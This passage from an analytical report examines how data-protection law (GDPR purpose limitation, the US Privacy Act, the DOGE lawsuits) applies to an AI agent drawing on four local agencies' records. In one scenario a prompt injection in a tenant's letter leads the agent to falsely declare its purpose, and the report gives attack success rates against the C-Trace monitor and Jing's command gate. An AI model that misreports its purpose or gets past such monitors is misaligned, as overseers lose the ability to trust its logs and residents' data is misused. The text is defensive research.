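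The law is harder to apply when nobody orders a mass comparison. If benefits offices across a state use the agent in 4,000 interviews each working day, with one lookup in each, it makes a million lookups over 250 working days, each requested separately by a caseworker for a different applicant. Agencies that exempt single queries could argue that all million are exempt. The statute sets no number at which queries become a matching program, and the 1982 guidance, which looked for a "substantial" number of records, gave no figure either. By the end of the year, the agent would have compared a million people's details with a federal system without any board having considered whether it should.

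If the Act does cover such lookups, agencies would need one agreement for a whole class of queries, because approval takes months and they could not seek it for each lookup. This is possible, since officials at the Department of Agriculture told GAO that states already had such an agreement with the Social Security Administration for checking individual applicants for food assistance. However, that system makes the same check each time, while the city's agent may decide which records to consult only after reading the first few. An agreement for agents would have to reconcile this with the rule that the agencies list every data element in advance.

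## Purpose limitation

A matching agreement allows two agencies to compare records only for the purpose it states. European law puts a similar restriction, called purpose limitation, on nearly every organisation that handles personal data. An organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research, explains that holding people's data gives an organisation power over them, and that the rule lets it use that power only for the purpose it declared.

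### The European rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The organisation may not then process the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Processing includes almost anything done with data, such as reading, combining or sharing it. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards.

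Other new purposes may also be compatible. Article 6(4) explains how the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, should judge them. It can skip the test if the person consents to the new use or if certain kinds of law authorise it. Otherwise it must consider at least these five factors, which the Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects' data and GDPR* sets out:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
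- the context of collection, especially the controller's relationship with the person;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it concerns health or criminal convictions;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The article does not weight the factors. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice required "a concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, according to Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*. The new use must also stay within what people can legitimately expect. Helbing notes elsewhere that a controller that breaks the rule cannot fix the breach by invoking a different legal basis afterwards.

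The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, which were still before the Council of the EU in June 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). A draft Council text would clarify that scientific research needs no separate compatibility test.

### Use, access and consent

Least privilege limits what data an agent can access, and purpose limitation restricts how it may use that data. Suppose the city's agent reads Ms Rivera's clinic appointments to rank families for a call, a task that requires them. Later in the session, it uses the appointments to suggest how much rent she can afford. This doesn't violate least privilege, because the agent already has the appointments in working memory and opens nothing new, but it does violate purpose limitation.

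The GDPR has a separate rule, data minimisation, that restricts organisations to the personal data their purpose requires. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) compares managing agents' access to least privilege, and points out that an organisation must define its purpose before it can tell which data it needs. A vague purpose therefore weakens both purpose limitation and data minimisation.

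Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and purpose limitation applies whichever ground an organisation relies on. A benefits agency can collect income figures without consent because a statute requires it to, but it still can't use them for whatever it likes. Consent also covers only the purposes that the person agreed to. If Ms Rivera lets the clinic text her reminders, she has not agreed to let it tell the housing authority when she attends. She could agree to that as well, but a tenant who fears eviction may not feel free to refuse, and the GDPR recognises only freely given consent.

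### Routine use in the United States

The US Privacy Act has a similar rule in its exception for "routine uses", which lets an agency disclose a record without consent only for a purpose compatible with the one it was collected for. The agency must describe the use in the Federal Register and allow 30 days for comments. The rule covers only disclosures outside the agency, not access by the agency's own employees, which was at issue in the ruling on DOGE and the Office of Personnel Management.

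Broad notices weakened the rule. Agencies write the notices themselves, and the Department of Defense published "blanket routine uses" that applied across many of its record systems. One of these let the department pass a record to law enforcement if it suggested a violation of law. Agencies could also disregard compatibility. Before Project Match, the Civil Service Commission's general counsel objected that the government had not collected its employees' records to detect welfare abuse, but the Commission released them anyway.

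Courts have sometimes required more than a published notice. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), the Service had given its investigative file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. A federal appeals court held that compatibility required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the reasons for gathering the information and for disclosing it. This is close to the European court's test. But no one applied the test until the reservist found out about the disclosure and sued, whereas the Service could publish a broad notice in advance.

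### Nissenbaum's rival account

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed in 2004 that privacy depends on contextual integrity. On this account, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. Five things describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality. A nurse who tells a consultant about a patient's symptoms follows the norms of medicine, but would break them by telling the patient's landlord. Nissenbaum allows that a new practice may improve on an old norm, but asks whether it serves the values of the setting.

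The two accounts differ when a clinic declares an unusual purpose from the start. Suppose the clinic states in large type on its registration form that it records appointments to organise care and to help the housing authority assess tenants. This purpose is specific and explicit. If it is also legitimate, sharing the appointments doesn't change the purpose, so the compatibility test doesn't apply. Other parts of the GDPR, including its strict rules on health data, might still forbid the sharing. Contextual integrity gives a more direct objection. Even with this notice, patients expect a clinic to keep their visits from a creditor, and some would miss treatment if it didn't.

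The accounts usually agree, because the GDPR's compatibility factors include context and the court's test includes people's expectations. Contextual integrity has the advantage that nobody can satisfy it just by writing a broader purpose. However, its norms are hard to apply to new practices, and no settled custom governs an agent that works for four institutions. Existing AI law may not help much. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the EU's AI Act does not adequately address contextual integrity when agents work across personal and professional settings.

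### May clinic appointments decide a rent plan?

Suppose the city were in the European Union. The housing authority has to decide whether Ms Rivera can repay her arrears in instalments, and how much she should pay each month. The agent proposes to consider her clinic appointments, because two visits a week suggest that she cannot work full time.

The link between the purposes is weak. The clinic recorded the appointments to organise her care, and the housing authority wants to estimate what a debtor can pay. Illness can reduce income, but the benefits agency's figures show her income more directly.

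The context also counts against the proposal. Ms Rivera dealt with the clinic as a patient, so she would expect its staff to see her appointments but would not expect her creditor to see them.

The dates of regular appointments reveal something about a person's health, and the Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive because of what it reveals indirectly. If the dates count as health data, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The housing authority would need that exception even if the new purpose were compatible.

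The agent might recommend smaller instalments, which could help her, or it might predict that she will default and recommend refusing the plan, which could lead to eviction. It might also be wrong about her work, since she may still work a full shift after going to the clinic.

Safeguards would do little here. Encryption keeps out thieves but not the housing authority, and replacing her name with a code would not help, because the authority must know whose plan it is deciding. The clinic could replace the dates with a note that she attends often, but how often she attends is the sensitive information.

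The use is therefore probably incompatible unless Ms Rivera consents or a law authorises it. The caseworker could instead ask her whether anything limits what she can pay, and let her decide whether to mention her treatment.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the clinic's original grant. Ranking families for a helpful call has milder consequences than setting a debt, but the other factors are much the same. An honest assessment might have kept the clinic's records out of the combination. To assess the consequences, the clinic's managers would have had to ask what other data the agent would combine with the appointments, a question that was not on their form. But each institution would assess only its own data. If all four found the ranking compatible, Article 6(4) would not limit how many sets of records could be combined for one purpose.

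### What makes purpose hard for an agent

A caseworker might ask the agent to "help the Riveras stay in their home". Almost any use of the four silos could serve that goal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent divides a broad goal into sub-tasks, orders them and adjusts its plan as results arrive. For the Riveras, it might look up the arrears, notice a fall in income, search the clinic's calendar for a cause and then draft a rent plan, which nobody had mentioned when the session began.

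The city must then decide whether to test only the goal or every sub-task. Testing only the goal may miss the change from finding families who need help to deciding what one of them must pay, but testing every sub-task may require someone to interrupt the agent repeatedly. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic duty is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. This would show that the agent can read appointments and draft rent plans, but not whether it used the appointments to draft the plans.

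The agent may also declare the purpose itself. Suppose the clinic's server requires a purpose with every request and accepts "eviction outreach", and the model fills in the field. The model may write "eviction outreach" while preparing a rent plan, because the phrase worked before or seems close enough to the truth. An instruction hidden in a tenant's letter could also make it write this. The clinic's log would then show an approved purpose for every request, but the only evidence for that purpose would be the agent's own statement.

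### Guidance from Spain and the United Kingdom

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an agent as a means of processing data, for which the controller remains responsible, and states that using one "is not a purpose in itself". An agent should use data only for the stated purpose, and the controller must inform people before using their data for a new one.

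An organisation can keep an agent's memory in one store and let the agent choose what to use, or divide the memory by activity, case and user. The AEPD recommends that organisations consider dividing it, at least between activities with different purposes, so that the agent cannot use credentials a user supplied for one activity in another. It also suggests limiting the tools and data available for each activity, and adopts the Agents Rule of Two as a minimum security threshold.

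The AEPD also notes that information can accumulate without any new grant of access. If several activities share one language model, its logs may collect prompts and conclusions about the same person from all of them. A reviewer who checked only the agent's access tokens would miss this. The AEPD advises that the shared component keep almost no content, and that each activity keep its own log.

Divided memory would keep the clinic's appointments out of a separate rent-plan activity. But the ranking uses all four silos in a single activity, so the agent could still combine them there. The AEPD sees a possible benefit here, because an agent can process necessary sensitive data without showing it to staff. For example, the city's agent could show caseworkers the order of the calls but not the appointments.

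The UK's ICO published its early views on agentic AI in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is not formal guidance. In the summary, *Tech futures*, the ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly so that agents can take on open-ended tasks. It also expects that more capable agents might reuse information collected for another purpose. The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing, and says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. Some of the people it consulted preferred to give agents more information at the start, because context improves the agents' results.

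An agent's purpose can be strictly bounded and still very broad. The city could write "help prevent evictions" in the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and connect four tools, and the agent could set rent plans from clinic appointments while staying within those bounds. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) reject the worry about broad purposes as a misunderstanding of the technology. They argue that the system prompt and tools strictly bound an agent's purpose, so if it reads too much, a developer has failed to restrict its access. They are right to put the responsibility on people, but restricting access in this way does not by itself make the purpose narrow.

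The UK's wording may create another gap, because a use that fails as one change of purpose might pass as two. According to the ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, a controller under UK law now compares a new use with "the purposes for which the controller collected the data", whether it collected the data from the person or from someone else. If the city obtained appointments from the clinic to rank families, the city's original purpose would seem to be ranking, not medical care. The clinic would compare care with ranking, and the city would compare ranking with rent plans. Both changes look smaller than a direct change from care to rent plans, though the sensitivity of the data would still count in each comparison.

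### Tying each tool to a purpose

Software can assign the purpose instead of relying on the one the agent states. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor that inspects all tool calls and replies and can block any of them. It checks compliance with four GDPR rules: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to have data erased.

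The operator first writes a policy that lists the permitted purposes, the data each one needs and the purpose of each tool. In the researchers' shopping assistant, the refund tool serves "support", which needs an email address and an order number. The marketing tool serves "marketing", which needs only the email address and the customer's prior consent. The monitor ignores a user's claim to have consented yesterday, because only the application's own consent system can record consent.

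For each event e, the monitor takes the tool's purpose from the policy and adds any other purpose that the request names. If Π(e) is the resulting set and D is the set of purposes the operator declared, the purpose check requires:

Π(e) ⊆ D

If a user asks the assistant to export an address for analytics, the monitor blocks the call because the shop never declared analytics as a purpose. The minimisation check allows a call to carry any data that at least one of its purposes needs, so a call with more purposes can carry more kinds of data. Similarly, an agent with more grants can reach more records.

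The researchers tested four simulated agents that ran on GPT-4o mini and never refused a request. In 100 dialogues with each agent, they tried to get it to use data for an undeclared purpose. The table shows how many attempts succeeded under four conditions, one of which used Microsoft's Presidio, a filter that looks for personal data in individual messages.

| Simulated agent | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace | C-Trace without its purpose check |
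|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 59 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline | 49 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Medical | 73 | 69 | 0 | 19 |
| Banking | 58 | 57 | 0 | 9 |

The last column is low because the consent check catches many of the same attacks. C-Trace also stopped every violation of the other three rules and blocked no legitimate dialogues. It typically took about two millionths of a second per event.

These results assume that the monitor labels all the data correctly. Kahani and colleagues describe them as a test of the rules' logic, not a guarantee for real deployments. When they removed 10% of the data labels at random, up to 12% of violations in a category got through. When they added false labels at the same rate, the monitor wrongly blocked up to 16% of ordinary dialogues. Attacks on purpose limitation failed even with half the data labels missing, but only because the researchers left the purpose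 labels intact. The experiment does not show what happens when the monitor gets the purpose wrong.

This could happen in the city's case. Suppose the policy ties the clinic's calendar to ranking, and the agent opens it while drafting a rent plan. Unless the request mentions the plan, the monitor will label the call as ranking and allow it. If the agent then writes "attends a clinic twice a week" in the plan, the minimisation check can block that, because the policy does not list health data as necessary for rent plans. But if the agent merely proposes $40 a month instead of $60, the monitor receives only the amount, which contains no health data to block.

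The purpose check also tests only whether a purpose is on the list. It does not apply the five factors of Article 6(4), so the shop could make the analytics export pass by adding "analytics" to its policy.

### Purposes broad enough to permit anything

The city could declare that its agent exists "to support residents' wellbeing". Ranking families, setting rent plans and reporting parents for poor school attendance would all arguably fit that purpose. A sceptic could conclude that purpose limitation restrains only organisations that word their purposes carelessly, and the blanket notices in the United States give this objection some support.

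The GDPR partly addresses this by requiring that purposes be specified. European data protection authorities have given "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague. A practical test is whether the wording rules out something the agent could otherwise do. "Choosing which tenants to telephone this week about arrears" rules out rent plans and reports about parents. A drawback of such narrow wording is that the city would need a new decision whenever the agent found another useful step. The city also writes the wording itself, and a regulator may not read it until someone complains.

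Requiring outside approval would make that review happen earlier. Matching agreements already require approval, though the boards that give it have rarely refused. The clinic might judge the city's wording more strictly than an agency's board judges its own agency's plans, because the clinic could lose patients and would gain little from the ranking. It could reject "wellbeing" and accept the narrower sentence about telephone calls.

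Binding each tool to a purpose would then help enforce the approved wording. It cannot narrow a broad purpose, because C-Trace would accept a policy that tied all four of the city's tools to "wellbeing". But outsiders can be allowed to inspect the policy. Kahani and colleagues also wrote theirs in a form that auditors can run on stored logs with standard software, and its results matched the monitor's in all 720 test runs. The clinic could use such a check to confirm that the city had not widened the policy after approval.

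Even the narrow purpose might justify access to all four silos if the agent needed them to choose whom to call. The city should test whether it does before requesting access. If arrears and income alone identify nearly the same families, the city has no reason, under data minimisation, to request the clinic's and the school district's records.

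## One team with access to many agencies: the DOGE cases

In the United States, the Privacy Act also applies a test of need. It lets a federal agency disclose a record to its own officers and employees if they "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". From January 2025, the government relied on this need-to-know exception to give staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to records at several agencies. The resulting lawsuits are the closest human precedent for an AI agent with access to many institutions.

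President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025 to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient. The order required each agency head to set up a DOGE team inside the agency and to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

### How access to several agencies stays internal

Suppose a DOGE analyst also joins the staff of the government's personnel agency, which gives her an account and treats her use of its records as an employee's ordinary work. The Treasury and the Social Security Administration then take her on too. Each agency decides internally, considering only whether she needs its own records, and no outside body reviews the combined access. That access alone requires no matching agreement, because formally no record has left the agency that holds it, though a computerised comparison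 of the records might require one.

DOGE staff were often attached to more than one agency. According to the appeals court ruling in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), the Social Security team consisted of five special government employees, who hold temporary posts, and six people on loan from other agencies. In a suit against the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), which represented the workers, argued that many DOGE agents at OPM in practice worked for other agencies.

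If they did, the exception might not cover them, because it applies only to an agency's own officers and employees. That question is still open in a Washington case about the Labor Department, the health department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that Judge John Bates refused to rule for either side without a trial, because the two sides still disputed whether DOGE's affiliates were the agencies' employees.

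The city's agent could accumulate access as the analyst did, although the Privacy Act does not cover the four local institutions. If each institution gives the agent a service account in its own staff directory, each will see the agent as an internal user whose duties require certain records.

### The dispute over silos

On 20 March 2025, the President signed a second order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". According to *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (Venzke, 2025), it requires agency heads to give designated officials access to all unclassified records, let agencies share and consolidate those records, and change guidance that hinders this. The order also calls for data from every state program that receives federal money.

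The government argues that keeping records separate hides fraud and waste. A benefits office cannot detect unreported wages that appear only in another agency's files, and the savings from computer matching give this argument some support. An investigator may also be unable to say which records are suspicious before searching. In *Defendants response to plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025), the government argued that DOGE team members were employees of the agencies and needed the record systems to do their jobs. In the Social Security case, it also argued that people who accept other employees' access to their records are not harmed when DOGE employees have the same access.

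The challengers see the silos as protection. Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that barriers between databases limit officials to the records they need for their work, and that a consolidated database would let them search hundreds of facts about anyone. For example, a political appointee could look through tax records for donations to civil rights or gun-rights groups and use them to discredit opponents. People unfamiliar with a database may also misread it. Venzke attributes DOGE's supposed discovery of 120-year-olds collecting benefits to not knowing how Social Security's old software handles missing dates.

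Venzke would still allow temporary links between records for specific projects, so both sides accept some sharing. They disagree mainly about whether officials must first explain which records they need and why.

### Social Security and the Supreme Court

Two unions and an advocacy group sued the Social Security Administration in February 2025. They argued that the agency broke the law by giving DOGE access to records with people's names attached, even if nobody misused them. On 17 April, Judge Ellen Hollander issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court decides the case. To get one, plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without it, and that fairness and the public interest favour it.

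Hollander found that the government had not explained why the team needed so much personal data. A former acting chief of staff at the agency had testified that fraud reviews normally start with anonymised data, and that reviewers see named records only for suspicious entries. The injunction similarly allowed DOGE staff to use anonymised records after the usual training and background checks, and to get particular named records if they explained in writing why they needed them.

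The appeals court voted nine to six against suspending the injunction. Judge Robert King wrote that the evidence showed "no need for such access", according to Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025). But on 6 June, the Supreme Court suspended the injunction during the appeal in *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025). When deciding whether to grant such a stay, a court considers whether the applicant is likely to succeed and would suffer irreparable injury without it, whether the stay would harm others, and what the public interest requires. The Court concluded that these factors favoured the government, and it allowed the team access "in order for those members to do their work". It did not explain why they needed the records. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in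 dissent that the government had shown no concrete harm from waiting.

In April 2026, the full appeals court vacated the injunction, again by nine votes to six. A different group of nine judges agreed that the plaintiffs probably had standing, meaning an injury real enough to let them sue. Heytens and colleagues compared the plaintiffs' complaint to a patient's complaint that a psychiatrist gave the patient's private journal to the office janitor, who read it. The patient loses privacy even though the janitor and the psychiatrist work in the same office.

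Three of those nine nonetheless voted to vacate the injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, since a court could later award damages or order DOGE to destroy its copies. The other six judges who voted to vacate considered the Supreme Court's stay decisive. The court did not decide whether DOGE needed the records.

By then, the government had corrected its account. Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026) dates the correction to January. The government admitted that DOGE had shared Social Security data through an unauthorised outside server, and that team members might have agreed to give data to a political group seeking to overturn election results in some states. Heytens called these admissions "alarming" but could consider only the evidence Hollander had when issuing the injunction. On that evidence, a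 small team inside the government held the data, so a later order to destroy it seemed workable. Such an order would be much less reliable if copies had reached an outside server.

The case then returned to Hollander, who on 26 June 2026 refused the government's request to rescind or suspend an order of 14 April (Hollander, 2026, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*).

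### The ruling against OPM

Federal workers and their unions sued OPM in February 2025, and Judge Denise Cote blocked DOGE's access to OPM's records that June. Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025) quotes her view that it was "especially unlikely" that any DOGE agent had ever needed administrative access.

On 20 October 2026, Cote went further and held on summary judgment that OPM had broken the law. A court grants summary judgment without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the facts that matter, so Cote was deciding whether the access was lawful rather than predicting who would win. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), she found that OPM had violated two provisions of the Privacy Act, one restricting disclosure and one requiring security safeguards. She ruled for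 the government on a separate claim that DOGE had acted beyond its legal powers.

SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reports that OPM gave 20 people administrative permissions without the required privacy training and without following least privilege. The government said DOGE needed access to modernise OPM's systems, but it did not explain why this work required personal information when earlier modernisation projects had not, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). Cote also found no evidence that OPM had granted the access because of modernisation.

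In late October, the judge had yet to decide on a remedy. The government argued that none was necessary, because no DOGE agent still had access and OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared the plaintiffs' data. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want DOGE agents to delete any copies they still have. EFF also asked the court to stop OPM from disclosing records to employees on the basis of a "need to be prepared" for future events. The same objection would apply to giving an AI agent access in case a later task requires it.

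### Suits for damages and suits that failed

Five federal employees have brought a proposed class action in Washington against OPM and the Treasury, seeking damages for the exposure of their data. Judge Christopher Cooper refused to dismiss it on 4 March 2026, as Marr (2026) reports in *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward*. At that stage, he had to decide only whether the employees had adequately alleged a concrete injury, so he made no finding on whether DOGE needed the records. He treated the case as different from the one in which the Supreme Court granted a stay, partly because these plaintiffs wanted money and not just an order blocking access. In August he declined to reconsider, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

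However, damages may do little to prevent accumulation. The Privacy Act provides them for "intentional or willful" violations, so an agency that carelessly approved one more grant of access than it should have might owe nothing.

The day after Cooper's decision, another Washington judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ruled for the government in a suit by unions over access to Treasury payment data. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026) reports that the unions had standing but had not identified a "final agency action". The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies' decisions, requires one. That could be a serious obstacle when access grows gradually, because there may be no single decision to challenge.

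### The health department's plan to share data

In August 2026, more than 20 states sued to stop the federal government from gaining broad access to data on people in a benefits program for low-income families, according to ABC News' *States sue to block feds from sharing personal data of millions* (2026). In a separate case in Brooklyn, nonprofits challenged a plan by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to share aid recipients' details, including immigration status, with the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. Law360's *Nonprofits Urge Court To Block HHS From Sharing Aid Data* reports that the nonprofits' lawyers argued HHS had "no statutory authority whatsoever" to share the data.

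In September, a New York federal judge refused to block the plan because the nonprofits had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*). That month, Judge James Boasberg in Washington denied a request from states to block Homeland Security's access to welfare data (Moore, 2026, *Boasberg Hands Trump Admin a Win in Fight Over DHS Access*).

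These cases concern transfers between agencies, so the exception for an agency's own employees would not by itself justify the transfers. The New York decision was based on harm, so it did not settle whether anyone needed the records or whether the plan was lawful.

### Must officials show a need for particular records?

Cote's ruling is the best legal support for requiring officials to show why they need particular records. It is based on the evidence, though it comes from one trial court and an appeals court could disagree. Hollander's injunction applied a similar rule, but the Supreme Court suspended it.

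One appeals panel took a broader view in August 2025, in a case about DOGE's access at the Education Department, OPM and the Treasury. Judge Jay Richardson wrote that DOGE's employees had a "broad and open-ended duty" to improve efficiency and technology, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Can Maintain Access to Federal Personnel Data, Court Rules*. Employees with such a broad duty may also need broad access. The full appeals court later rejected the panel's reasoning on standing and on how to estimate a plaintiff's chances of winning, but it left in place the panel's decision to lift the injunction.

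The narrower reading seems better. If a broad duty were enough, an agency could justify almost any access by writing a vague job description, much as the city could by saying that its agent supports "wellbeing". Under Social Security's practice, reviewers can search anonymised data first and then request the named records that look suspicious. This largely answers the usual objection that investigators cannot identify fraudulent records before seeing them.

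The housing authority could do the same with the city's agent. The agent would first sort through arrears records that identify tenants by code number, and the authority would release names only for the 40 families who seemed most at risk. But requiring a written explanation for each name would be a weaker safeguard against an agent than against a person, because a language model could write 400 plausible explanations in minutes, a task a DOGE employee would find tedious. Someone other than the agent would therefore have to check the explanations.

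Like least privilege, even a strict test of need applies to one agency's records at a time. An analyst with a real need at three agencies could pass the test at each and gain access to all three agencies' records.

### Rulings that come after the data has moved

OPM began giving DOGE agents access in January 2025. Judge Cote blocked the access about five months later and ruled it unlawful after 21 months. Venzke warned in April 2025 that court decisions might not come until weeks or months after agencies had shared or consolidated data.

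Courts can still prevent some harm. Cote's 2025 injunction stopped further access at OPM, and an injunction from Hollander limited DOGE's access at Social Security for seven weeks before the Supreme Court suspended it. But these orders work only if the government obeys them, and it later admitted that it might not have fully obeyed an earlier temporary order from Hollander.

Suing earlier does not necessarily solve the problem either, because plaintiffs can be too early to prove harm. The nonprofits in the New York case challenged a plan to share data, and the judge found that they had not shown irreparable harm. Plaintiffs can also be too late to get an order. Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* reports that in September 2026 another New York judge dismissed the states' claims over DOGE's access to Treasury data as moot, with nothing left to decide, because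 DOGE had been dissolved.

But Cote rejected a similar argument from OPM, because the end of DOGE's temporary organisation in July 2026 had made the same conduct less likely to recur but had not ruled it out. FedScoop reports that she also thought OPM had timed its new safeguards to match deadlines in the lawsuit. Even so, an agent can read thousands of records in the time it takes a lawyer to draft a complaint, so refusing access beforehand protects records better than ordering copies deleted afterwards.

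### How DOGE differs from an AI agent

The people with access in the DOGE cases were identifiable. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Cote ordered the government to name 16 DOGE agents in its court records. She described some of them as "notably young and inexperienced". An agency can train or dismiss them, and a court can question them about what they copied. But if the city's AI agent misuses a record, responsibility may be divided among the caseworker who gave the instruction, the city staff who connected the tools and the company that supplied the model.

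An AI agent is not an officer or employee, so a federal agency would probably treat it as a tool and ask whether the employee using it needed the records. That test works when one employee starts one task, but the DOGE rulings do not settle whose need counts when an agent runs overnight for a whole department.

DOGE's broad access was also deliberate. The President had ordered agencies to provide it, whereas nobody in the city's case decided that one agent should have all four sets of records. The DOGE cases are therefore good evidence of how an exception for internal access can work across many agencies and how courts respond, but weaker evidence of how often access accumulates by accident.

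### Two proposals to reform the Privacy Act

In February 2026, Representative Lori Trahan's office published *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a plan for rewriting the Act. It would replace the need-to-know and routine-use exceptions with exceptions for specific purposes. Agencies would face stricter rules for riskier purposes and lighter ones for harmless uses, which the office considers needlessly difficult today. An executive order alone could no longer supply the purpose, a change that would have directly affected DOGE because its duties came from such an order.

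The plan also aims to make remedies easier to get. Courts could recognise privacy harms that cost the victim no money, and they would have clearer power to issue orders as well as award damages. A new body in the legislative branch could use activity records from agencies' computer systems to inspect high-risk uses of data as they happened. Because it could examine more than one agency, it might notice the analyst's three accounts before anyone sued. It would also need strict limits, since activity records from many agencies could reveal a lot about the people whose files officials open.

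Bloch-Wehba (2026) also calls for the Act to cover more and for independent oversight, in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, an article for the legal site Just Security. Under both proposals, agencies would no longer be the only judges of their own access. Trahan's office gives Congress the central role in oversight, which would put the new body outside the President's control but could expose it to party politics.

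Abolishing the need-to-know exception would not by itself prevent accumulation, since several agencies could still approve the same broad purpose for the same person. Trahan's office would put agencies' record notices, matching agreements and privacy assessments into one public inventory that computers can search, which would make such overlaps easier to find. The inventory would cover only federal agencies, so it would not show the city's four grants.

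## Rules that forbid combinations of access

A rule about combinations blocks a request because of the access the same person or program already has, even if the request would be acceptable by itself. Such a rule could stop an analyst from collecting access to several agencies, which a test of need at each agency does not do. Organisations relied on these rules long before computers existed, and several designs from 2026 apply them to AI agents.

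### Separation of duty

Separation of duty means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. At a housing authority, one clerk might approve a refund of overpaid rent and another send the money, so a dishonest clerk would need an accomplice.

The static form of the rule forbids any employee from ever holding both roles. The dynamic form lets an employee hold both but not use them together, which usually means in the same login session. A small office may need the dynamic form, because the clerk who approves refunds on Monday may have to send payments on Thursday when a colleague is ill.

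Both forms can also apply to reading records. A static rule would prevent the city's agent from holding tokens for both the clinic and the housing authority at the same time. A dynamic rule would let it hold both but use only one per session. The static rule protects better against theft, because a thief who copied the agent's tokens would not get both. But somebody has to know that the agent holds the first token when the second institution issues another. The city's software can apply a dynamic rule by itself, because it handles every request the agent makes.

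Separation of duty relies on two people rarely conspiring or making the same mistake. Two agents may run on the same model and read the same malicious text, so they are less independent than two people.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a design that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules. Each approval works once and covers only the exact file contents the gate examined, so the agent cannot swap the file afterwards.

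The benchmark had 313 cases on a Windows computer, including 117 working attempts to get a dangerous command past the rules. With no gate, 98.3% of those attempts succeeded. A simple gate that checked the text of commands reduced the success rate to 43.6%, and the full design reduced it to 30.8%. When Jing also ran the agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, the rate fell to 7.7%. That last drop came entirely from the sandbox, which would work without any separation of duties.

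The full system also refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%), though with so few tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. All six refusals occurred because the sandbox blocked changes in places where the gate allowed them, so better configuration might prevent some of them. Jing did not study collusion between agents, although agents may be able to approve their own requests by routing them through one another. The results support having separate software check an agent's actions, but the study tested commands on one computer, not limits on which records an agent may read together.

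### The Chinese Wall

In 1989 Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned a rule from finance into a mathematical model. An analyst who knows one client's secrets must not advise that client's competitor. In the model, all the files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A person may open a file only if one of these conditions holds:

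- the person has already opened something in the same company's dataset;
- the person has opened nothing in that conflict-of-interest class.

Suppose a bank and two oil companies are clients, and a new analyst hasn't opened any of their files. She may start with any client. If she opens Oil Company A's files, she may still open the bank's, because the bank and Oil Company A do not compete, but she may no longer open Oil Company B's. If she had started with Oil Company B, she would have lost access to Oil Company A's files instead.

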